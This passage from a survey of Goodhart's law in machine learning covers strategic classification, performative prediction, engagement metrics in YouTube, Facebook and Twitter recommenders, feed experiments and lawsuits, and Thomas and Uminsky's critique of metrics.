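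They also proved that a subsidy for the poorer group can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the two groups are equally large, scores are evenly spread, and the lender would rather accept an unsound applicant than reject a sound one. The best cutoff is then 625, the highest that every sound member of the poorer group can afford to reach. If the lender pays part of that group's costs, so that its members can afford 40 points instead of 25, it can raise the cutoff to 640. An applicant from the poorer group with a score of 620, who used to buy 5 points for 20 per cent of the loan's value, now has to buy 20 points for 50 per cent. Sound applicants in the other group also pay more, and only the lender gains, because it makes fewer bad loans.

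### Gaming and real improvement

All of these results make the strong assumption that every change is fake. An applicant who raises a credit score by paying off debts may really have become a safer borrower. A lender should want to encourage this, but a rule designed only to resist gaming may discourage it.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, defined improvement as a change that raises both the score and the quality the decision maker cares about, and gaming as a change that raises only the score. Their main example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If writing open-source code makes people better engineers, the company's rule will improve its applicants, but if good engineers just happen to enjoy open-source work, applicants who take it up to get the job will be no better than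 before. Past data could show the same correlation between open-source work and engineering ability in both cases.

They then proved that nobody can reliably design rules that encourage improvement without solving this causal problem. The proof uses a hypothetical procedure that, given any data and any costs, either produces a rule that leads people to improve or reports that none exists. Suppose open-source work and skill are related, but it is unclear which causes the other. The procedure is run with skill as the goal, in a setting where people can change only their open-source work. If it finds a rule, open-source work must cause skill, and if it reports that none exists, skill must cause open-source work. Running the procedure once for each pair of related quantities would reveal the direction of every cause in the system, which observational data alone generally can't do.

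Miller and colleagues said that this doesn't make good incentives impossible. The theorem only rules out finding them from correlations, however much data there is. A company could instead run an experiment, for example by paying some randomly chosen engineers to contribute and testing their skills later.

The incentive a rule creates also depends on how hard each way of raising the score is for people, not only on whether the rule relies on causes. An exam score doesn't cause knowledge, but a rule based only on exam scores will still make pupils learn more if studying is the easiest way to raise the score. If buying the answers is easier, the same rule will produce cheating. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) later built both causation and difficulty into a learning method, by dropping the assumption that a person's true outcome stays fixed when their features change.

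### Predictions that change the outcome

A model's predictions can change people's outcomes even when no one acts strategically. A bank that thinks a customer is risky may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) used this example to introduce a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict, with strategic classification as a special case. The theory covers both causal and adversarial failures, as Manheim and Garrabrant classify them.

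According to a 2023 survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, also called *Performative Prediction*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern had already argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one forecast can still come true after it is published, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

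A numerical version of the bank example, adapted from a coin-tossing example by Perdomo and colleagues, shows how a model might arrive at such a forecast. Half of the bank's customers are risky and half are safe. If the bank treated everyone alike, 70 per cent of the risky customers and 30 per cent of the safe ones would default. But the bank sets interest rates by its forecasts, so each percentage point a forecast is above 50 per cent raises the real default rate by a fifth of a point, and each point below 50 lowers it by the same amount.

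The bank starts by forecasting 70 per cent for the risky group, charges them more, and finds that 74 per cent default. It retrains its model on the new data and forecasts 74 per cent, and then 74.8 per cent default. The next round gives 74.96, and the forecasts soon settle at 75 per cent, where the forecast and the outcome agree. Such a model is "performatively stable", because it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. If $D(\theta)$ is the data that results from using a model with settings $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the model's error (or loss) on a case $z$, a stable model $\theta_{PS}$ satisfies

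$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

The bank's forecast will now match its records year after year. But 5 of every 75 defaults in the risky group happen only because of the interest rates that the forecast led the bank to charge. The bank can't see this in its records because it has stopped trying other rates. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which nothing people hear challenges their beliefs.

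A "performatively optimal" model has the lowest error once its own effects are taken into account:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

The only difference is that the data now change with every model under consideration. In the example, the stable model has an average squared error of 0.1875. The optimal model has a lower average squared error, 0.1833, even though its forecasts are almost 7 points off for both groups. It forecasts a default rate of 83.3 per cent for the risky group, where the actual rate is 76.7 per cent, and it errs by the same amount in the other direction for the safe group. Its average squared error is lower because extreme forecasts push the groups' default rates further from 50 per cent, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict.

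So the bank can reduce its error by making its customers more predictable, even though this drives more of the risky ones into default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, and recommender systems could do the same by changing their users' tastes. "Optimal" here refers only to the error, which is a proxy and does not measure whether customers are better off.

### When retraining settles down

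Companies often deal with changing data by retraining their models again and again. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this leads to a stable point. Their condition involves three numbers:

- $\varepsilon$, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit.
- $\beta$ limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss, which tells the training procedure which way to adjust the model.
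- $\gamma$ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. It has to be greater than zero, a property called strong convexity.

Retraining is certain to converge to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

and after $k$ rounds the remaining distance to that point is at most $(\varepsilon\beta/\gamma)^k$ times the original distance. Roughly, retraining pulls the model towards the best fit for the current data, using the new model moves the data, and the pull has to be stronger than the movement. In the bank example the distance falls to a fifth in each round, from 5 points to 1, then 0.2, then 0.04.

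Without a limit on sensitivity, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which an outcome always happens if the model predicts a probability below one half, and never happens otherwise. Retraining then switches between predictions of 1 and 0 forever. They also prove that retraining can fail if any one of the three conditions is missing.

The condition guarantees that retraining works even in the worst case, so retraining may also work when the condition doesn't hold. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a credit market using data on 18,357 real borrowers, who could manipulate three of their ten features. When the model took only one small training step per round, it still converged if its effect on the borrowers was weak, although none of the settings met the theoretical condition for that method. Convergence outside the condition matters because the theorem doesn't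 cover the neural networks that most companies now use, whose loss is generally not convex. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows how to reach stability without these conditions, using algorithms that do nearly as well over time as the best fixed model would have done.

Convergence is only reassuring if the stable model is good. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for strongly convex losses, stable and optimal models are close when sensitivity is low. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) emphasized that in general they can be far apart, and proposed methods for finding the optimal model directly. In the example above, those methods would reduce the bank's error but cause more defaults in the risky group.

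### How real people respond

Most work on strategic classification assumes that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. If they did, applicants would either move exactly to the cutoff or not move at all. Scores would pile up at the cutoff, with none just below it.

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, collected evidence that this often doesn't happen. In 2003, American lenders commonly required a credit score of 620 for their best rates, but the distribution of scores that year shows no jump at 620. (Lenders also used other information, and not all had the same cutoff.) The review site Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a reason to post a few fake reviews, but researchers found no significant jump at the rounding points either. New York's high school exit exams did show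 jumps at the pass marks, because teachers raised the marks of pupils just below the line. The jumps disappeared after the state changed its grading procedures. Few loan applicants know the rule and control their score completely, as those teachers did.

These departures from the model greatly change its conclusions. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that a simple cutoff rule has no stable point if even a tiny share of applicants never adapt. At a high cutoff, the lender turns away sound applicants who didn't know they had to inflate their scores. Retraining then lowers the cutoff, which lets other applicants game it again, so the cutoff keeps swinging between high and low. They also proved that a lender who assumes perfect responses will choose a cutoff at least as high as under any other model in a broad class, and so impose the greatest social burden. Their alternative model assumes that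 people aim at a slightly wrong target, which leads to lower cutoffs and restores stable points.

Some mistakes may be systematic, however. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) studied people who misjudge how much each feature counts, a tendency their user studies supported. These people put too much effort into some features and too little into others. This can leave the firm better or worse off than if everyone were rational, so we can't assume that human error only weakens gaming.

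The assumption of known costs is harder to replace. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, showed that a decision maker who knows the costs can make a prediction formula manipulation-proof by judging each candidate on the behaviour it would provoke. They also showed that standard cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data as a test, fails to detect vulnerability to manipulation, because the people in that data had no reason to manipulate anything. A formula can therefore pass every such test and still fail in use.

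In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured how hard it is for people to change the behavior they are scored on, in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built a smartphone app that imitated digital lenders, which use people's phone habits to decide how much to lend. First they paid participants to change certain habits, such as the number of calls they made in a week, and recorded how far each habit moved. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. They then offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income, and told some of them how it made the guess.

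When participants knew the formula, ordinary machine learning models performed 23 per cent worse on average. Björkegren and colleagues put the loss at about 8 per cent for models that took the measured costs into account. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that the responses were very noisy, and that participants who hadn't seen the formula often changed their habits in the wrong direction. Real loan applicants have more at stake and more time to learn, so publishing a real lender's formula could well cause larger losses.

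## Engagement as the target of recommender systems, 2012 to 2026

Just as borrowers adapt to a lender's formula, people who make videos or write posts adapt to the formula that decides how many others see their work. That formula is part of a recommender system, which picks items for each user from a huge stock, such as the posts in a Facebook feed or the videos on YouTube's home page. Most large platforms pick mainly by predicted engagement, which they have treated as a proxy for what users want. YouTube in 2012 and Facebook in 2018 each decided that their engagement measure was a poor proxy and replaced it with one they expected to serve users better.

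### How predictions become a ranking

When a user opens an app, the system gathers candidate posts and estimates how this particular user would react to each one. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten types of engagement, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The system then has to turn these predictions into a single score. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), whose *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, describe the core of the calculation as a weighted sum. With three predictions it looks like this:

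$$\text{score} = w_1\,P(\text{click}) + w_2\,E[\text{minutes watched}] + w_3\,P(\text{comment})$$

Suppose a click has a weight of 1, a minute of watching has a weight of 0.2, and the company is considering two weights for comments.

| | Friend's holiday video | Argument about a local election |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Expected minutes watched | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Chance of a comment | 0.02 | 0.06 |
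| Score if a comment counts 1 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Score if a comment counts 5 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Raising the weight above 3 moves the argument ahead of the holiday video, even though the posts, the user and the predictions stay the same. Real systems often add hundreds of other terms, including estimates of an item's quality, but the weights affect the ranking in the same way.

Companies mostly want users to keep coming back, so in principle they could look for the weights that maximize long-term use. Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to do this. Experiments must be so large and long that a company can test only a few combinations of weights, and past records mislead because heavy users differ from light users in many other ways. Teams therefore judge most changes by experiments of one or two weeks, which measure clicks and viewing but are weak evidence of whether people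 will still be using the service in two years.

Ranking by engagement keeps people on a platform. Since 2016 Twitter has kept a group of users on a feed that shows the newest posts first, and they saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day than other users.

### YouTube's move to watch time

Until 2012 YouTube chose its suggestions to increase the number of views. This rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, because a view counted even if the viewer left after a few seconds. In March 2012 YouTube began to favour watch time when suggesting videos, and it later did the same for search results.

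YouTube gave its reasons in a blog post that year, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. If people watched more, the company wrote, "it signals to us that they're happier" with what they had found. It also had commercial reasons, since the average household still watched several hours of television a day and more time on YouTube meant more chances to earn money for its partners. The new target was the length of the whole viewing session, so a video also got credit for what people watched after it.

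Views fell by 20 per cent immediately, according to *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a later account by YouTube. Watch time rose, and the company later claimed growth of 50 per cent a year in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. YouTube estimated that by 2018 recommendations accounted for about 70 per cent of all watch time, according to ADL, an American anti-hate organization. Some creators immediately started making shorter videos so that more viewers would reach the end, while others made longer ones to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that both tactics could backfire.

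The change seems to have reduced clickbait. But Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who later founded the watchdog group AlgoTransparency, thought it had created a new problem. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) summarizes his argument that watch time favoured conspiracy theories, because viewers who become convinced that the rest of the media is lying will watch more YouTube. If he is right, the recommender increased watch time partly by changing viewers' beliefs, which is an example of what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering.

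YouTube later conceded part of this, writing that "not all watchtime is equal" and giving the example of staying up late watching random videos. The company now asks some users to rate videos from one to five stars, counts only four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict the ratings of everyone who didn't answer. But some people are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, so YouTube also pays human evaluators to identify "borderline" content, which it has demoted since 2019. This cut by 70 per cent the time people in the United States spent on recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to.

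YouTube denies that borderline videos are especially engaging. Flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than other videos, and when the company demoted tabloid-style content, total watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. The average number of views doesn't really address Chaslot's point, which was about how long convinced viewers stay. The tabloid result is better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time had fallen by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, so a team that relied on a two-week test would probably have cancelled the change.

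The Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns on internet issues, argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of well-being. Users can object to a recommendation by pressing "Not interested", but *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) found that 44 per cent of the 300 American adults it surveyed didn't know the button existed.

### Did YouTube radicalize its viewers?

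The best-known accusation against YouTube, which goes further than Chaslot's, is that its recommendations led ordinary viewers step by step down a "rabbit hole" to extremist videos. Thomas and Uminsky treated this as one of the most alarming results of optimizing a metric, but later research has mostly not supported the accusation.

Researchers have tested the claim in two main ways. Some had bots, or people following fixed rules, click on whatever YouTube suggested, and found that the suggestions became ideologically slanted. Others tracked real users' browsing over many months. On average, these users did not watch more radical content over time or as a session got longer, and those who did watch it tended to visit similar sites elsewhere. Milli and colleagues note in their article about Twitter that users often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

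Both sets of results can be right, because a bot accepts every suggestion, unlike most people. Together they suggest that the recommender offered slanted material, mainly to people who already wanted it, and rarely converted anyone. But an average over many viewers can hide a large effect on a few, and a study that began after the demotions of 2019 can't show what the system was doing in 2016.

### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

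Facebook gave its users five new reactions in 2016: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017 its ranking formula counted each one as five likes, according to internal documents described in The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. Facebook reasoned that a post that drew a reaction had made a stronger emotional impression than one that drew only a like (Nieman Lab, 2021).

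In 2018 Facebook overhauled its News Feed to promote what it called meaningful social interactions (MSI) between friends and family. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited research suggesting that content from brands and publishers was less beneficial to people's well-being. Facebook explicitly chose its new target as a proxy for well-being, whereas YouTube had hoped that watch time would reflect satisfaction with its videos.

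That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were now the ones that spread. His example was a BuzzFeed list of 21 things that white people supposedly tend to say, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters were criticizing BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble finding readers. The Wall Street Journal made the email public in 2021, in a story included in a congressional hearing record (U.S. Congress, 2021).

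BuzzFeed depended on Facebook traffic, so Peretti had a business reason to complain. But Facebook's own researchers had reached a similar conclusion. In internal memos, they wrote that the change was making the News Feed "an angrier place", and that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism. The memos also showed that Zuckerberg resisted some of the proposed fixes, according to the Journal report quoted by Slashdot.

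The formula counted comments but took little account of why people wrote them, so a congratulation and an insult both raised the score. This error would have been fairly harmless if publishers had kept writing the same things, but they could see which posts did well and had a strong incentive to write more like them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the result combines a causal failure with an adversarial one.

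Facebook also tested whether the change had achieved its purpose. Cunningham and colleagues report that the company kept a holdout group on the old ranking and surveyed 100,000 people after six months. General well-being did not differ between the two groups. In another test, the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction with Facebook rose by 0.5 per cent. These comparisons leave out the effect on publishers, who were now writing for the new formula, because both groups read posts by the same publishers. If the whole News Feed had become angrier, both groups would have suffered.

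An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 looks like an example of extremal Goodhart. Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Among the 1 or 2 per cent of posts that reached the most people, "bad for the world" posts were more common than average and "good for the world" posts were rarer. Zuckerberg had similarly written in 2018 that people engage more with content as it gets close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

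Another internal experiment suggests that ranking for engagement can eventually reduce engagement. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active than the others. In 2021 the company stopped promoting political posts on the basis of predicted comments and shares.

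### Inferring value from behaviour

Both companies had used their own judgement to choose which behaviour to reward. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, proposed using data to infer how strongly each behaviour indicates what users value. All three were working for Twitter or advising it, and they tried the method on notifications sent to millions of its users.

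In "From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" (2021), Milli, Belli and Hardt used measurement theory, which social scientists apply to qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as political ideology. In their model, a user either values an item ($V=1$) or doesn't ($V=0$), and the system should rank items by the probability that $V=1$ given everything the user did. To estimate this, they needed one "anchor", a behaviour whose meaning they were willing to assume. They chose Twitter's "See less often" button, on the assumption that nobody presses it on a tweet they value. They rejected the "favourite" button because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation.

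A simplified version shows how the anchor works. Assume that users value half of all notifications, and that pressing the button is connected with other behaviour only through value. The rejected notifications then show how people treat notifications they don't value. For any behaviour $X$, such as replying, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(V=1 \mid X) = 1 - \frac12 \cdot \frac{\text{rate of } X \text{ among rejected notifications}}{\text{rate of } X \text{ among all notifications}}$$

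If users reply to 1 per cent of all notifications but to only 0.2 per cent of those they reject, a reply implies a 90 per cent chance that they valued the tweet.

Clicks are harder to interpret, because people often have to open a tweet to find out that they don't want it. If users click on 10 per cent of all notifications and 12 per cent of the ones they reject, a click lowers the estimated chance that they value a notification from 50 to 40 per cent. If they click on 25 per cent of the ones they reject, the formula gives an impossible result of minus 25 per cent.

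The same problem arose with the real data. The simplest model gave negative probabilities for almost every behaviour. A second model accounted for required steps, such as opening a tweet before replying to it, but a click still counted as evidence against value, with a 32 per cent probability that the user valued the tweet. When Milli and colleagues also accounted for people clicking before they pressed "See less often", that probability rose to 65 per cent. It was 77 per cent for watching a video and 93 per cent for replying.

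The jump from 32 to 65 per cent shows how much still depends on the designers' assumptions. Milli and colleagues listed five kinds of evidence that psychologists use to judge whether a test is valid, but checked their model against only one, whether the results fit theory's predictions. They suggested comparing the results with users' survey answers, but left that for later. The figure for replies is hard to reconcile with BuzzFeed's 16,000 comments. If someone writes an angry reply and never presses the button, the model counts it as a sign of value. Some Twitter users were already reporting and dismissing tweets to help their own account or cause, and a ranking built on such a button would give more people a reason to misuse it.

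### Asking users what they want

The journalist and computer scientist Jonathan Stray has argued for measuring well-being and asking people for their considered opinions. In a post for the Partnership on AI, *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, Stray warned that optimizing the wrong metric can cause harm. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) developed the argument in *What are you optimizing for?*, using ideas from AI alignment research.

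They found that companies usually fix recommenders one problem at a time. Staff notice something bad, such as clickbait, train a model to recognize it, and adjust the ranking to show less of it. This can work, but only after the problem has spread and only for problems that the designers notice. A fix can also create a problem that is harder to measure. For example, optimizing for time spent instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

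Stray and colleagues recommended using the well-being questionnaires that governments already use in public policy. They also wanted the people affected to help design the system, as in one volunteer food delivery service where drivers, donors, recipients and staff worked out the matching rules together. For social media, they suggested showing users a summary of what they had seen in the past month, giving them time to think about it, and asking whether they were happy with it.

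Platforms have adopted the easier half of this programme. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop were already surveying users about individual posts and using the answers to predict how other users would respond. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

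Predicted answers are still a weak proxy for real ones, and one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between them. By the usual regression calculation, a post whose predicted rating is two standard deviations above average would be expected to have a real rating only 0.4 standard deviations above average. Well-being is even harder to use, because changes in ranking usually move it by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A company could track well-being over years, but could hardly use it to choose between two comment weights after a two-week test.

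### An audit of Twitter's feed

In a 2023 audit, Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. That February, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each one came from. The effects below compare Twitter's ranking with the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

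| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. Users said they liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall than those in the chronological feed, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political tweets, so engagement and stated preferences conflicted at least for political tweets.

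Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Stated preferences are therefore also an imperfect proxy if the goal is a less divided public. Hostile tweets became much rarer when the researchers chose the less hostile tweet whenever a reader wanted two equally.

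The audit is good evidence of what the ranking selected, because each person served as their own comparison. It is much weaker evidence of lasting effects, because participants gave their opinion of the other side immediately after reading each tweet.

### Changing the feed for months

Academics ran the largest test of lasting effects with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 American election. They changed the feeds of randomly chosen users who had agreed to take part. In one experiment, Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a mostly chronological one. Other experiments reduced reshared posts or showed people less from sources that shared their politics. The researchers published these results in *Science* and *Nature* in 2023, and a related study, published in 2025, tested the removal of political advertisements.

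The chronological feed reduced time spent over three months by about 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. Neither it nor the other changes had a significant effect on affective polarization, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram, probably because the ordinary ranking also included quality terms, which the chronological feed lacked.

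These results are strong evidence that switching one person to a chronological feed for a few months will not make that person less partisan. They don't rule out political effects from engagement ranking. Publishers and politicians went on writing for the millions of people whose feeds had not changed, so the experiments could not detect the damage Peretti had complained about. The experiments also compared Meta's ranking only with a chronological feed, so they don't show what a ranking designed for some other goal would do.

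*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), tested this. Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange people's feeds without the companies' involvement, which helped because, according to *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), platforms have increasingly restricted collaborations and access to data. From September 2024 to February 2025, they assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third added news from 95 credible outlets. The other two favoured political posts that challenged stereotypes or that both Republicans and Democrats would probably like.

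Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 points, about as much as it has grown every two and a half years in recent decades. An earlier ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues (2025) found a reduction of 2.1 points. The new effect is well below the 0.05 standard deviations that Cunningham and colleagues give as the usual limit for such changes, so it may not conflict much with the null results from 2020.

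People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. If X was trying to maximize the time people spent there, it was not doing so very well, and a less divisive feed would not necessarily have hurt the company. Participants' well-being didn't change, but they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly when the researchers added news or posts that challenged stereotypes.

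The polarization result warrants some caution because it was one of ten main outcomes, it only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the final survey had 3,739 responses. The experiment also covered only desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so the effect might be larger if a platform made the same change on all devices.

### Courts and legislators

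American courts have approached engagement as a question of product design. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. The verdict came a day after another one in New Mexico, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million and blamed designs that kept users hooked, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, a ruling covered in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and the companies appealed in July. Another trial of Meta opened in August, with possible damages of as much as $1 trillion, Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*

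Critics think the lawyers who brought the Los Angeles case found a way around Section 230, a 1996 American law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that they did this by relabelling editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects, and that experts reject the science of addiction behind the verdicts. The legal question is difficult because the company alone chooses how much a comment counts in ranking posts, but that choice affects users only through the posts it moves up or down.

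The feed experiments can't settle these cases because they measured average effects on adults, mostly on political attitudes, while the jury had to decide whether particular designs had harmed one child. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1 per cent may be a change of 10 per cent for a tenth of users. A feed full of diet videos is harmless to most people but may be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

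Legislators have mostly tried to let people avoid engagement-based feeds. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, goes further by restricting personalized feeds for minors unless a parent consents. The default matters because few people change their settings. In 2022, between 1 and 10 per cent of Twitter users had switched off the ranked feed. According to a Meta document quoted in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, 0.72 per cent of Instagram users hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the feature on themselves, but 35 per cent left it on when it was the default.

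## The general critique of metrics and benchmarks, 2019 to 2022

Moritz Hardt and various co-authors wrote about leaderboards, loan applicants and Twitter notifications, but treated each as a technical problem with its own mathematics. Rachel Thomas (2019), in the blog post *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, argued that problems of this kind were all one problem, because most AI works by optimizing metrics and so inherits whatever goes wrong when people optimize metrics. Thomas and David Uminsky expanded the post into a preprint in 2020 and a journal article in 2022.

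### From many cases to one thesis

Thomas and Uminsky argue that "by definition, deep learning is a process in which a measure is the target", since training a neural network means reducing an objective function. They infer from this and four other claims about metrics that AI makes the usual risks worse because it is so good at optimizing.

Their claim that metrics are only proxies rests partly on a study of stroke prediction. Researchers found that the best predictors of a future stroke in patients' medical records included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, got the right tests and received the billing code for a stroke, not who had suffered one, so the prediction model had mostly learned to recognize people who use a lot of health care.

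They also claim that people will game any metric that has enough power over them. When England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals kept patients queuing in ambulances or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Officially, 90 per cent of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey only 69 per cent said they were. Essay-grading software used in at least 22 American states gives good marks to computer-generated gibberish that contains plenty of sophisticated words.

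The third claim is that metrics overemphasise the short term, which is easier to measure. The American bank Wells Fargo wanted lasting customer relationships and measured them by how many extra products each customer took (cross-selling). Under intense pressure to raise that number, employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. The last claim is that companies collect many online metrics in addictive or manipulative settings. A survey of about 11,000 shopping websites found manipulative design on one in nine. A click on such a site is poor evidence of what the person would choose elsewhere.

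The range of cases makes the thesis persuasive, but the cases don't all support the same conclusion. The billing codes were a bad measure of strokes before anyone optimized for them, so that case shows a poor proxy rather than Goodhart's law. The hospital and bank cases fit the law very well, but neither depended on AI.

### Does training a model trigger the law?

A measure can remain useful after it becomes a target. A spam filter usually gets better at catching spam as it trains, including in mail it has never seen. Recht and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 suggest that the same is true of a whole field working to improve its scores on a benchmark.

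Training does make one measure useless, the error on the training set. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) counts overfitting as an instance of the law, and in the literal sense it is one. But the training error is still a good target, so the filter may be excellent, and its performance is measured on the test set instead.

A test set would not have revealed the stroke model's problem, because the held-out records contain the same billing codes as the training records. The model could pass the test while predicting the wrong thing, and better optimization would only make it better at predicting who sees doctors. Hennessy and Goodhart pointed out that a test set also can't show how people will behave once a model is used to make decisions about them.

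The harm from optimizing a proxy depends on how its errors are distributed. Optimization does little harm in Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional case, where the errors are normally distributed. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that if extreme errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the relationship reverses among the highest scorers, so that a higher score goes with a worse result.

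So the definition alone can't show that the law will do damage. Thomas and Uminsky conclude more cautiously, claiming only an "increased likelihood" that AI heightens the risks. That seems right, because a stronger optimizer is more likely to reach the cases where the proxy and the goal diverge.

### Several metrics, one decision

Thomas and Uminsky recommend keeping metrics but using several at once, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people a system will affect. Several metrics should be harder to game than one. Their example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work, integrity and mentoring. They also advise against combining the metrics into a single score.

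But a bonus is a single number, so somebody at the firm has to decide how much good mentoring makes up for mediocre client service. Choosing a model raises the same difficulty. Suppose a company must pick one of three spam filters:

| Filter | Accuracy (%) | Time per email (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 400 |
| B | 89 | 50 |
| C | 88 | 60 |

The company can reject C without weighing speed against accuracy, because B is both faster and more accurate. To choose between A and B, it has to decide whether 3 points of accuracy are worth 350 milliseconds. If it picks A, it has in effect treated each point as worth at least about 117 milliseconds, even if nobody wrote that down.

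It could instead set a limit for each metric, such as 100 milliseconds per email. This avoids setting an exchange rate between metrics, but choosing the limit is still a value judgement. Limits also encourage their own kind of gaming. Thomas and Uminsky cite research on Soviet production targets, where results clustered near the threshold.

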